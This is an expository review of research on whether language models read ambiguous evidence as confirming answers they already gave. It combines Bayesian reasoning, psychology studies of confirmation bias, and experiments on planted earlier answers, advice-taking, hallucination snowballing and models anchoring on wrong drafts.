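# Whether language models read ambiguous evidence as confirming answers they already gave

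## What the question means and how a fair reader would behave

A large language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment (a "token") is in a given text, and builds its replies by choosing one token after another. In conversation it often has to answer before it has all the information, such as when it suggests a diagnosis before seeing the blood test or blames a component before seeing the logs. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model's earlier answer changes how it interprets later information, and in particular whether it takes unclear information as support for that answer. In people, psychologists count this as a form of confirmation bias, which is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes.

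Suppose an engineer tells a model that the checkout page of a web shop keeps hanging, and asks why. The model names an overloaded database as the most likely cause and a faulty network link as the only serious alternative. The engineer then pastes in a log line showing that a database request timed out after thirty seconds. Both causes would produce that line equally often. If the model replies that the log confirms its diagnosis, it has made a mistake, even if the database later turns out to be at fault. A sound reply would be that the timeout fits both causes equally well, and that the database is still the better guess for the same reasons as before.

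### The earlier answer as part of the input

The model receives its first reply again as text, rather than remembering it as the engineer does. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, the interface keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer sends the full conversation record each time. OpenAI also describes its requests as independent and stateless. It offers to store conversations on its servers, but even when a developer chains replies together this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier turns as input. When the log line arrives, the sentence blaming the database is therefore in the input too, and can affect the reply like any other text there.

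Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. With OpenAI's models, whether that reasoning is available in later turns depends on the model and the developer's settings. The context may therefore include the model's earlier statement blaming the database but not the reasoning behind it.

The earlier answer also doesn't have to be genuine. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. Experimenters do this to insert a planted answer, which the model never gave but which appears in the conversation as its own.

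Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage or by looking at its token probabilities. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, used token probabilities on a set of logic puzzles in which facts about invented objects arrive one at a time. They took the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer ("yes", "no" or "unknown") as its confidence in that answer. The two methods may disagree. A model could put nearly all its probability on the word "database" and still write, when asked, that it is 75% sure.

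### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

The standard measure of what a piece of evidence is worth is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if its rival is true. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs, then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the model starts with 3 to 1 odds that the database is at fault, or 75% confidence. A log line that is twice as probable under a database fault raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. The timeout is equally probable under both faults, so its ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 75%. Evidence like this, which fits both answers about equally well, is ambiguous.

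If a reader instead counts each such line as favouring its own answer by a factor of 1.5, the small error compounds. After one timeout the odds are 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. After five they are nearly 23 to 1, or about 96%. A second reader with the same habit, who started at 3 to 1 for the network link, would be about 96% sure of the link after reading the same five lines, even though those lines favour neither answer.

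Someone could easily do this without wanting to be proved right. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, describes a tendency to ask only how well the evidence fits the favoured hypothesis and not how well it fits the alternative. For example, a timeout doesn't favour an overloaded database over a faulty link if both would produce one, but it can seem to if one considers only the database. Nickerson cites experiments in which people guessed the mix of coloured beads in a bag. Drawing a bead could raise their confidence in a guess even when that colour was equally probable under the guess and its opposite.

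Mixed evidence, unlike ambiguous evidence, contains some items that clearly favour one answer and some that clearly favour the other. If one log line favours the database by 4 to 1 and the next favours the link by 4 to 1, the two cancel and a fair reader who started at 75% for the database stays there. A reader who gives the first line its full weight but counts the second as only 2 to 1 ends at 6 to 1, or 86%. Confidence can therefore grow on balanced mixed evidence even when the reader has not mistaken an unclear item for a supporting one, so an experiment with mixed evidence cannot by itself show how a model treats ambiguous evidence.

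### Four behaviours that look alike

The model's final answer alone is often not enough to tell a fair reader from a biased one. In the table, four readers start at 75% for the database. Each sees the ambiguous timeout and, separately, a line that favours the network link by 2 to 1.

| Behaviour | Confidence after the ambiguous line | Confidence after the opposing line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
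| Keeps the answer, having weighed the evidence correctly | 75% | 60% | database |
| Ignores new evidence | 75% | 75% | database |
| Discounts opposing evidence (counts 2 to 1 as 1.25 to 1) | 75% | 71% | database |
| Counts unclear evidence as support (by a factor of 1.5) | 82% | 60% | database |

All four readers still blame the database. Keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the evidence against it may be too weak to overturn it. Ignoring new evidence even gives the right result when the evidence is ambiguous, and shows up as an error only when the evidence is informative. Only the reader who counts unclear evidence as support becomes more confident because of the timeout. Strictly, the question is whether language models do this.

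The distinction matters in practice because a model can keep its answer while describing the evidence correctly. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues asked models whether the conclusion now held, and whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or left it unchanged. In one family of puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the weakening facts as weakening, yet gave the right answer about the conclusion on only 20% of the same turns. It seems to have understood the evidence but failed to act on it. That interpretation is tentative, because the model had to answer the question about the conclusion first, and the order of the questions can evidently affect the labels. When the researchers reversed the order for six other models, correct labelling mostly fell, in the case of Google's Gemma-4-31B from 97% to 26%.

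The same benchmark contains facts that are irrelevant to the conclusion, and these too have a likelihood ratio of 1. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer on 36% of them in the easier puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so on about 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant facts shifted confidence more than relevant ones did. But this comparison measures only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so it cannot show whether confidence rose in the answer already given. An irrelevant fact is also less tempting to treat as evidence than a timeout, which at least looks meaningful.

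Research on language models uses the term "confirmation bias" for several different things. Sadhu and colleagues use it for the gap between a model's accuracy on facts that support its current answer and its accuracy on facts that defeat it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) apply it to how models choose tests. Their models had to discover a hidden rule about number triples, and often proposed triples that fitted their current guess when one that violated it would have been more informative. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the term for a tendency to amplify the framing of the user's prompt, which is close to sycophancy, a shift towards whatever the user seems to believe or want.

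These do not measure a single trait. Sadhu and colleagues and Jhaveri and colleagues both tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering. On Sadhu and colleagues' default-reasoning puzzles, where general rules hold until an exception turns up, thinking mode cut the accuracy gap from 67 percentage points to about 1. In Jhaveri and colleagues' rule-discovery game, it made the model's tests more one-sided. The ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though the model found the rule somewhat more often. A finding under one of these headings is therefore weak evidence about the others, or about how a model treats a log line that fits two causes.

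### The contrast that would show it

The smallest experiment that could answer the strict question uses two copies of a conversation record, identical except that the earlier answer names the database as the cause in one and the network link in the other. The experimenter then adds the same timeout line to both. If the model treats that line as evidence for the database in the first copy and for the link in the second, the earlier answer has changed how it reads the evidence. Planting the earlier answers makes this feasible, because a model on its own would seldom give both answers to the same description.

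To show bias, an experimenter must find that the two copies give the evidence different ratios. A difference in their final confidence is not enough, because they began with different levels and a fair reader would keep them apart. The experimenter can get the ratio by asking the model which cause the line favours and by how much, or by dividing the odds after the line by the odds before it. A fair reader's ratio is 1 in both copies. In the example, the biased reader's ratio is 1.5 in favour of the database in one copy and 1.5 in favour of the link in the other. A usable test needs further controls, including a copy with no earlier answer, to check that the model finds the line ambiguous. Even a clear difference would not convince everyone that the model had made an error, because Noor and Yang (2026) show in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that someone who follows Bayes' rule but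 doubts the source of the information can display a form of confirmation bias.

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people. In one by Darley and Gross, which Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Viewers who believed the child came from a well-off home judged her performance to be above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor home judged it to be below. The viewers had been given an expectation but had not yet committed to an answer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of expecting something from the effect of having said it.

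In the best-known study in the field, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave mixed evidence to 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The students rated how well each study had been conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading everything, both groups reported holding their original view more strongly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later studied how such ratings arise and found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and search harder for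 objections to them.

The lopsided ratings have held up much better than the hardening of views. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got very similar numbers. But they object that the original had no control condition, since every student saw both studies. When they randomly varied how much evidence of each kind people read, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. They add that replications found no polarisation when they measured attitudes before and after instead of relying on people's own reports of having changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude less strongly that polarisation is real but infrequent. People can evidently rate a study they dislike poorly and still learn from it, so it makes sense to ask a language model separately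 how it judges the evidence and what it now believes. Because each of the invented studies clearly supported one side, the original experiment tests how people discount opposing evidence. The less famous bead experiments come closer to the strict question.

There are four views on how language models treat answers they have already given. One is that a model defends its answer, much as a person defends a position taken in public. Another is that the model only continues the text in its context, whoever wrote it. A third is that models usually err in the other direction, giving up their answers too easily, especially when a user objects. The fourth is that an earlier answer may rightly affect how a model interprets unclear evidence, because the answer can carry information about how best to understand that evidence.

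## The view that models defend answers they have given

According to this view, a model that has blamed the database then treats that answer as a position to defend. Giving the answer makes the model more confident in it, so later evidence has to overcome this added confidence as well as the model's original reasons. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for the same effect in people, who become more confident in an option after choosing it, even without new evidence. If models have this bias, they should be harder to persuade when their earlier answer is still in the conversation than when it has been removed. The effect should also be smaller when a model believes someone else gave the answer.

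### Showing and hiding the first answer

Experimenters can delete a model's answer from the record, but they can't make a person forget what they said a minute ago. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment built on this difference. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, which later papers cite.

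The 2025 preprint focuses on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. In the first turn, Gemma answered a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers made the false option by raising or lowering the true figure by half, which kept accuracy near 75%. Gemma replied with only a letter, and the researchers measured its confidence from the token probabilities of "a" and "b". They had first used 40,000 separate questions to rescale these probabilities to roughly match how often the model was right.

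In the second turn, Gemma received the record again, together with a message about a second model that had answered the same question. The message gave this adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree with Gemma, disagree, or give no answer (shown as "xx"). The record showed Gemma's first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. This made 36 versions of every question, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. The trials with a hidden first answer and no advice served as a baseline. Because their prompts contained neither answer, any change in Gemma's answer came from the randomness of sampling or from small differences in the prompt.

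Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Making the answer visible also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence barely changed in the baseline trials, so asking twice doesn't explain the rise.

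The rise in confidence is an error because the visible letter added almost no information, so Gemma in effect counted its own guess as evidence. Gemma had written no reasoning, only a letter sampled at random from its own token probabilities. If it had given "b" a probability of 75%, finding "b" in the record was no reason to raise that probability.

The larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o also gained confidence from seeing their answers, by 0.20 and 0.14. OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for its early reasoning model o1-preview, but that model changed its answer in 42.6% of trials when the answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. GPT-4o fits the view less well than these averages suggest. Without advice, it changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a hidden one. But when the adviser disagreed, it changed visible answers 83.8% of the time,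 nearly as often as hidden ones (87.9%). All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

Kumaran and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the model's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. In this equation, a visible answer multiplies the odds in its favour by about four. They fitted the equation to four-option trivia questions, and it also predicted well on school mathematics problems, so the effect is not limited to questions about latitude.

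The researchers tested whether the model only repeats the letter in the record without processing the question again. They asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always gets right, and replaced its correct answer in the record with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8%, which rules out blind copying. The visible letter could still have a weaker influence, which might matter most when the model's confidence is low. With 75% confidence in an answer about latitude, the model lacks the good grounds for overruling the record that it has in the even-number task.

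Another possibility is that text in the prompt influences the model more than knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could read the facts as well as its earlier answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The best evidence for the view is that the bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that another language model of similar size had given the first answer. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Treating the same answer differently depending on who is said to have given it is an ownership effect. A fair reader would do the reverse, because another model's answer is a second opinion and should carry some weight, whereas rereading one's own answer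 adds no evidence.

But besides attributing the answer to another model, the message said that model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to correct "the original answer of LLM 1". The ordinary version didn't say the accuracy of Gemma's own answers was unknown. Gemma may have discounted the answer because its quality was doubtful, regardless of who had written it. A firm conclusion about ownership needs experiments that change only the label.

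Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency and compare it with an experiment in which people watched moving dots. Participants first chose between two directions of movement and then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates were strongly biased towards their first choice. One explanation is that people save effort by no longer tracking the alternatives once they have committed to a choice. A language model processes the whole conversation again for every reply, so it isn't obvious what effort it would save. The comparison describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain why a model would have it.

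### How the model weighed advice

So far the results concern confidence that rises without evidence. The experiment also shows how Gemma used new information, because the adviser's stated accuracy fixes how far a fair reader should move. An adviser who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to name an option if it is the true one. For a model that starts at 75%, or 3 to 1, this gives:

after agreement: 3 × 7/3 = 7, or 7 to 1, which is 87.5%

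after disagreement: 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, or about 1.3 to 1, which is 56%

In the example, a fair reader who starts 75% confident would gain 12.5 percentage points from agreement and lose 19 from disagreement. It would keep its answer in both cases, though only just after disagreement. A stronger reaction to disagreement is therefore not in itself a bias, so Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in Gemma's confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires. With the first answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the required size would take the model from 75% to about 27%, so it would switch to the other option, while a rise 1.095 times the required size would take it to about 89%. The ratios are averages over many levels of confidence and accuracy, so the example only gives a sense of scale. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o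 had similar ratios for opposing advice (3.40 and 2.44) and for supporting advice (1.26 and 1.08).

On a question with two options, a model that weighs evidence fairly should switch to a dissenting adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. With advisers who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, it should switch only when its confidence is below those levels. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively.

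The 50% adviser's advice is no better than a coin toss, as the message told Gemma, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. When this adviser disagreed with Gemma's answer, Gemma responded as a fair reader would if the adviser were right 77% of the time. It treated worthless evidence as a reason to doubt its answer. This isn't quite a test of ambiguous evidence, since an adviser plainly names one option and leaves nothing to interpret. Still, anyone who expects models to turn all information into support for their answers must explain why Gemma did the opposite here.

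The table shows how far each model's confidence in its first answer ended above or below that of a fair reader, in percentage points.

| Advice | Gemma 3 12B, answer hidden | Gemma 3 12B, answer visible | GPT-4o, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 | −15 | +14 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 | −2 | +5 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 | −31 | −25 |

When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, it ended 9 points too confident. This was the net effect of two errors that nearly cancelled, since seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence and the disagreement lowered it too far. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer, Gemma still overweighted the opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. It resisted the advice because it started out more confident, not because it gave the advice too little weight. In GPT-4o, the overreaction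 to disagreement was by far the larger error, and the model ended 25 points underconfident even when it could see its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions, because supporting advice raised their confidence hardly more than it should have. That conclusion is well supported only for trials with hidden answers, where Gemma had no visible answer to defend. When the answer was visible, confidence was mostly above 0.9 before any supporting advice arrived. Suppose seeing its answer lifts a model's confidence from 75% to 96%, or odds of 24 to 1. Agreement from the 70% adviser should then raise the odds to 56 to 1, or 98.2%. A biased model that treated the same agreement as 4 to 1 evidence would end at 96 to 1, or 99.0%. The difference is less than one percentage point, and the researchers acknowledge that this ceiling prevented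 them from testing for confirmation bias when the answer was visible. They leave open whether models show it in other settings.

The rise in confidence can also mislead anyone who runs the missing test. Suppose the model's confidence in the database diagnosis in the web shop example is 75% when it first answers and 90% after it receives the ambiguous timeout. The odds have risen from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, which would suggest that the model treated the timeout as favouring the database by 3 to 1. But its confidence might have reached 90% just because it saw its own diagnosis. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to ask for the model's confidence a second time with the diagnosis in view and no log line added.

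### Puzzles in which a new fact settles the question

Sadhu and colleagues gave models facts rather than advice, whose source a model may or may not trust. Their benchmark has produced the largest numbers in favour of the view that models defend their answers. Its default-reasoning puzzles use rules that allow exceptions. For example, if heavy blocks are normally on the table and block A is heavy, then block A is on the table unless a new fact makes it an exception. The objects have invented names, such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw", so models can't rely on what they know about the world. After each fact, a program works out whether the conclusion holds, fails or remains undecided, letting specific information override general rules. In a second family of puzzles, categories in a tree inherit properties from those above them, and an exception in one branch must not affect neighbouring branches.

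To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the turns on which a model's previous answer had been "yes", whether or not that answer was right. They then compared its accuracy on two kinds of new fact:

bias gap = accuracy when the fact strengthens the conclusion − accuracy when the fact weakens it

A gap of 0 means that the model is equally accurate on strengthening and weakening facts. Nine models, one of them with and without its thinking mode, worked on both families of puzzle. The researchers could test 19 of the 20 resulting gaps, and 17 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was GPT-5.1's 0.935 on default-reasoning puzzles, where it was right on 97.0% of strengthening facts and 3.5% of weakening ones. On the same puzzles, the gap was 0.082 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.008 for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode.

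These gaps depend heavily on the kind of puzzle. On the category trees, GPT-5.1's gap fell to 0.246, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 0.668 to 0.003. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that default-reasoning puzzles give a model more chances to stick to its answer, because they contain conflicting sources, misleading distractions and long series of exceptions. That may be so, but a general tendency to defend answers should also produce some gap on easier puzzles, and GPT-5-mini showed almost none.

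The size of the gap also depends on the order of the questions. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B appeared unbiased, with a gap of −0.007, when it judged the conclusion before labelling the new fact, but its gap rose to 0.259 when the questions were reversed. The gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking rose from 0.670 to 0.816. Of the six models tested in both orders, five had a larger gap in the reversed order and one was nearly unchanged. The existence of a gap is therefore fairly robust, but a gap near zero under one order is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

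Like GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B labelled facts as weakening a conclusion that it then kept. It got 85.1% of these labels right but only 14.9% of the conclusions. The researchers did not retest either model with the questions reversed, so it remains unclear whether the labels reflect real understanding in these two cases, which are the most striking.

It is also doubtful how much of the bias gap comes from models defending their answers. After a "yes", a strengthening fact leaves "yes" correct, while a weakening fact usually makes another answer correct. A model that always repeated its previous answer would therefore get a gap of 1, and so would a model that always said "yes". A strengthening fact that arrives after a "no" would distinguish the two explanations, because a model defending its answer would stay with "no", while one that leans towards "yes" would switch readily. Sadhu and colleagues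 exclude these turns from their analysis and, unlike Kumaran and colleagues, did not run a version with the earlier answers hidden.

They also regenerated the puzzles twenty times, replaced the invented names with real ones, and matched strengthening and weakening facts from the same stretch of conversation. The first two checks show that the models' accuracy is stable, and the matching rules out a difference in difficulty between stretches as the cause of the gap. None of these checks removes a leaning towards "yes", which may account for an unknown part of the gap.

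Sadhu and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer at the start and end of a stretch of conversation when the correct answer had changed between the two. GPT-5.1 did so in 43% of these stretches and Qwen3-32B without thinking in 48%, but GPT-5-mini did so in only 2%. GPT-5-mini got four out of five weakening facts wrong, but its 2% rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that it defends its answers. It may often have switched from "yes" to "unknown" when the correct answer was "no". The bias gap counts such a reply as an error, even though the model has withdrawn its "yes" rather than defended it.

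Even if defence caused the whole gap, that would not answer the strict question, because the weakening facts are clear. A model that fails to revise after one of them is ignoring or discounting opposing evidence. A less prominent measure in the benchmark comes closer. After a model has said "no", some later facts sound negative but change nothing, because the conclusion has already failed. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 84% of these facts as weakening the conclusion and Qwen3-32B without thinking labelled 79%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.1. Treating a fact that has no effect as a further reason for an earlier "no" is the behaviour the strict question is about.

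Sadhu and colleagues instead interpret these errors as a reaction to negative wording. The word "not" could prompt the label "weakening" whatever the model had said before. People also naturally say that a second objection weakens a claim that has already failed, even if the benchmark counts this as no effect. Deciding between the explanations would require giving a model the same inert fact after a "yes" and after a "no" and comparing the labels.

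### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

The view that models defend their answers implies that a model has some commitment to an answer apart from its evidence for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) looked for such a commitment. Eight models answered questions and said how confident they were. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to pass it on to a user or reply "I don't know". The models didn't know they would make this decision when they stated their confidence.

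If stated confidence is an estimate of being right, it should predict the model's later decision to pass along or withhold an answer about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran measured both on a scale from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction. For correctness, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For the decision, it is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model passed along has higher confidence than one it withheld. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average, while confidence taken from token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. In models that reason at length before answering, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

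This gap could arise without a separate commitment. A model could estimate its chance of being right, with some error, and withhold an answer whenever the estimate is too low. Its confidence would then predict its decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities, the best available guide to correctness in models that answer without reasoning. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a typical score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

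Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, the numbers it computes while processing text. Just after the model had answered, and before the prompt mentioned withholding, this activity predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with a score of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the score for predicting the decision to withhold was 0.68. Kumaran then shifted the activity in the direction linked to low stated confidence but not to low token probability, and the model withheld more answers.

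Kumaran's results make it more plausible that giving an answer commits a model to it, but they don't show that models protect that commitment against evidence. He didn't hide the answer in any trial and gave the models no new evidence. A model can hardly assess an answer before it has one, so a signal about whether to pass the answer on would have to appear late even without such a commitment. The part of stated confidence that is unrelated to correctness could also be a sincere but mistaken belief that the answer is right, and Kumaran says that a poorly calibrated estimate still counts as confidence.

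They matter more for how to test the strict question. If a model's stated confidence that the database is at fault rises from 75% before the timeout to 85% after it, the increase may reflect a greater readiness to defend the diagnosis, and the model may still have interpreted the log line correctly. The rise of 0.21 that Kumaran and colleagues found is less open to this objection because they measured confidence from token probabilities. Experimenters who have to rely on a model's own reports would do better to ask which cause the timeout favours, and by how much, than to ask how confident the model now is.

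## The view that models merely continue what is in their context

A model could behave in most of the ways described so far without being committed to its answers. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, where later sentences usually fit earlier ones. A paragraph that opens with a diagnosis, for example, tends to then give reasons for it. On this view, a model that has blamed the database keeps blaming it because that is the most likely continuation of the text, and it would do the same if someone else had written the diagnosis.

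### From one token to a false explanation

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an early demonstration of how this might work within a single reply. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 said it wasn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When they asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

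"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" bases its explanation on the limited computation a model does for each token. Checking whether a large number is prime takes more steps than the model can complete before its first token. But people usually say yes or no before they explain, and models do the same. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" on about 96% of the paper's questions, and ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) on 98%. The first word is therefore often a guess, and it stays in the context, where it affects every later token. For example, 9677 is prime, but after a statement that it is not, the most likely continuation is a pair of factors, so the model produces a false pair.

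Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They tested it on 1,500 yes/no questions. A third were about prime numbers, a third asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third asked whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 17%. The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about each false claim from its explanations. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

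These two figures may be too high. The researchers checked only false claims, so a model that tends to answer "no" to short factual checks would have done well without knowing much. Still, some of the checks were very easy, such as whether 10733 is divisible by 3. It is hard to believe that GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to avoid such errors.

An invented factorisation could still be a defence of the earlier answer, since people also make up reasons for hasty answers. When the researchers told the models to think step by step before answering, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. An error made during this reasoning fits continuation better. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then listed three. It rejected the invented flight when the researchers asked about it separately. ChatGPT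 had not yet given an answer to defend, but a list of three normally follows a statement that there are three options.

### Old mistakes and new ones

Snowballing happens within one reply, whereas the model in the web shop example sees its diagnosis again in a later turn. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied errors over many turns with a deliberately easy task. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

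To find out why, the researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves and varied how many of the totals were wrong. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Three much larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the planted errors increased.

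The scoring makes this hard to explain as models defending their earlier answers. A reply counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that stood by a wrong total of 57 and added 12 to get 69 would have been marked correct. A model that corrected the total would have been marked wrong, but this is unlikely to explain the errors, because models that reply without reasoning can add only a few numbers at once. The models made new mistakes, and a wrong total of 57 is no reason to make any particular mistake later. Sinha and colleagues suggest that another error is the most likely continuation of a record full of errors, much as a few worked examples in a prompt lead a model to continue in the same way.

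In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened its tendency to continue the text. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may be less exposed to its past because the history omits its earlier reasoning and it reasons afresh each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. That result is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers had to plant faulty reasoning in the history as well as wrong totals.

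Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. But an agent's early mistake can also harm its environment, for example by deleting a file that later steps need. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories with no environment behind them. It is therefore unclear how much of an agent's later trouble comes from rereading its mistakes and how much from their effects on the environment.

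### Wrong drafts by other models

If models only continue text, mistakes written by others should affect them too. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models wrong draft solutions to problems from eight tasks, covering mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. The prompt told the model to check each draft before solving the problem itself. The drafts for each task came from the three open-weight models that had done best on it. The researchers used only problems that those three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and sampled 16 solutions to each.

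The table shows the accuracy of eight of the models, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| Nemotron-7B | 62% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% |

Only three models wrote the drafts for each task, so most of the models were reading other models' mistakes and can't have been defending their own work.

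The researchers compared the models' solutions with the drafts in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count how many changes it takes to turn one solution into another. Solutions that a model wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions it wrote without one. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these puzzles fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two.

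Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks, except on a test that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, and solutions to the Game of 24 still resembled the drafts. The researchers also examined runs in which a model had itself correctly concluded that the draft was wrong. In such runs on one set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B got only 28.5% right, compared with 52% when it had seen no draft. The Nemotron models, however, partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft.

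The GPT-OSS-20B result is strong evidence that the draft influences the model for some reason other than defence, because a model has no reason to defend a solution it has just rejected. Using the draft could still be sensible. A wrong solution by a capable solver may contain a good strategy and one slip, and a person might start from it too. Models also did better when the draft was correct, so following what is in the context helps in general. The error is that the model gives the draft too much weight after finding it wrong.

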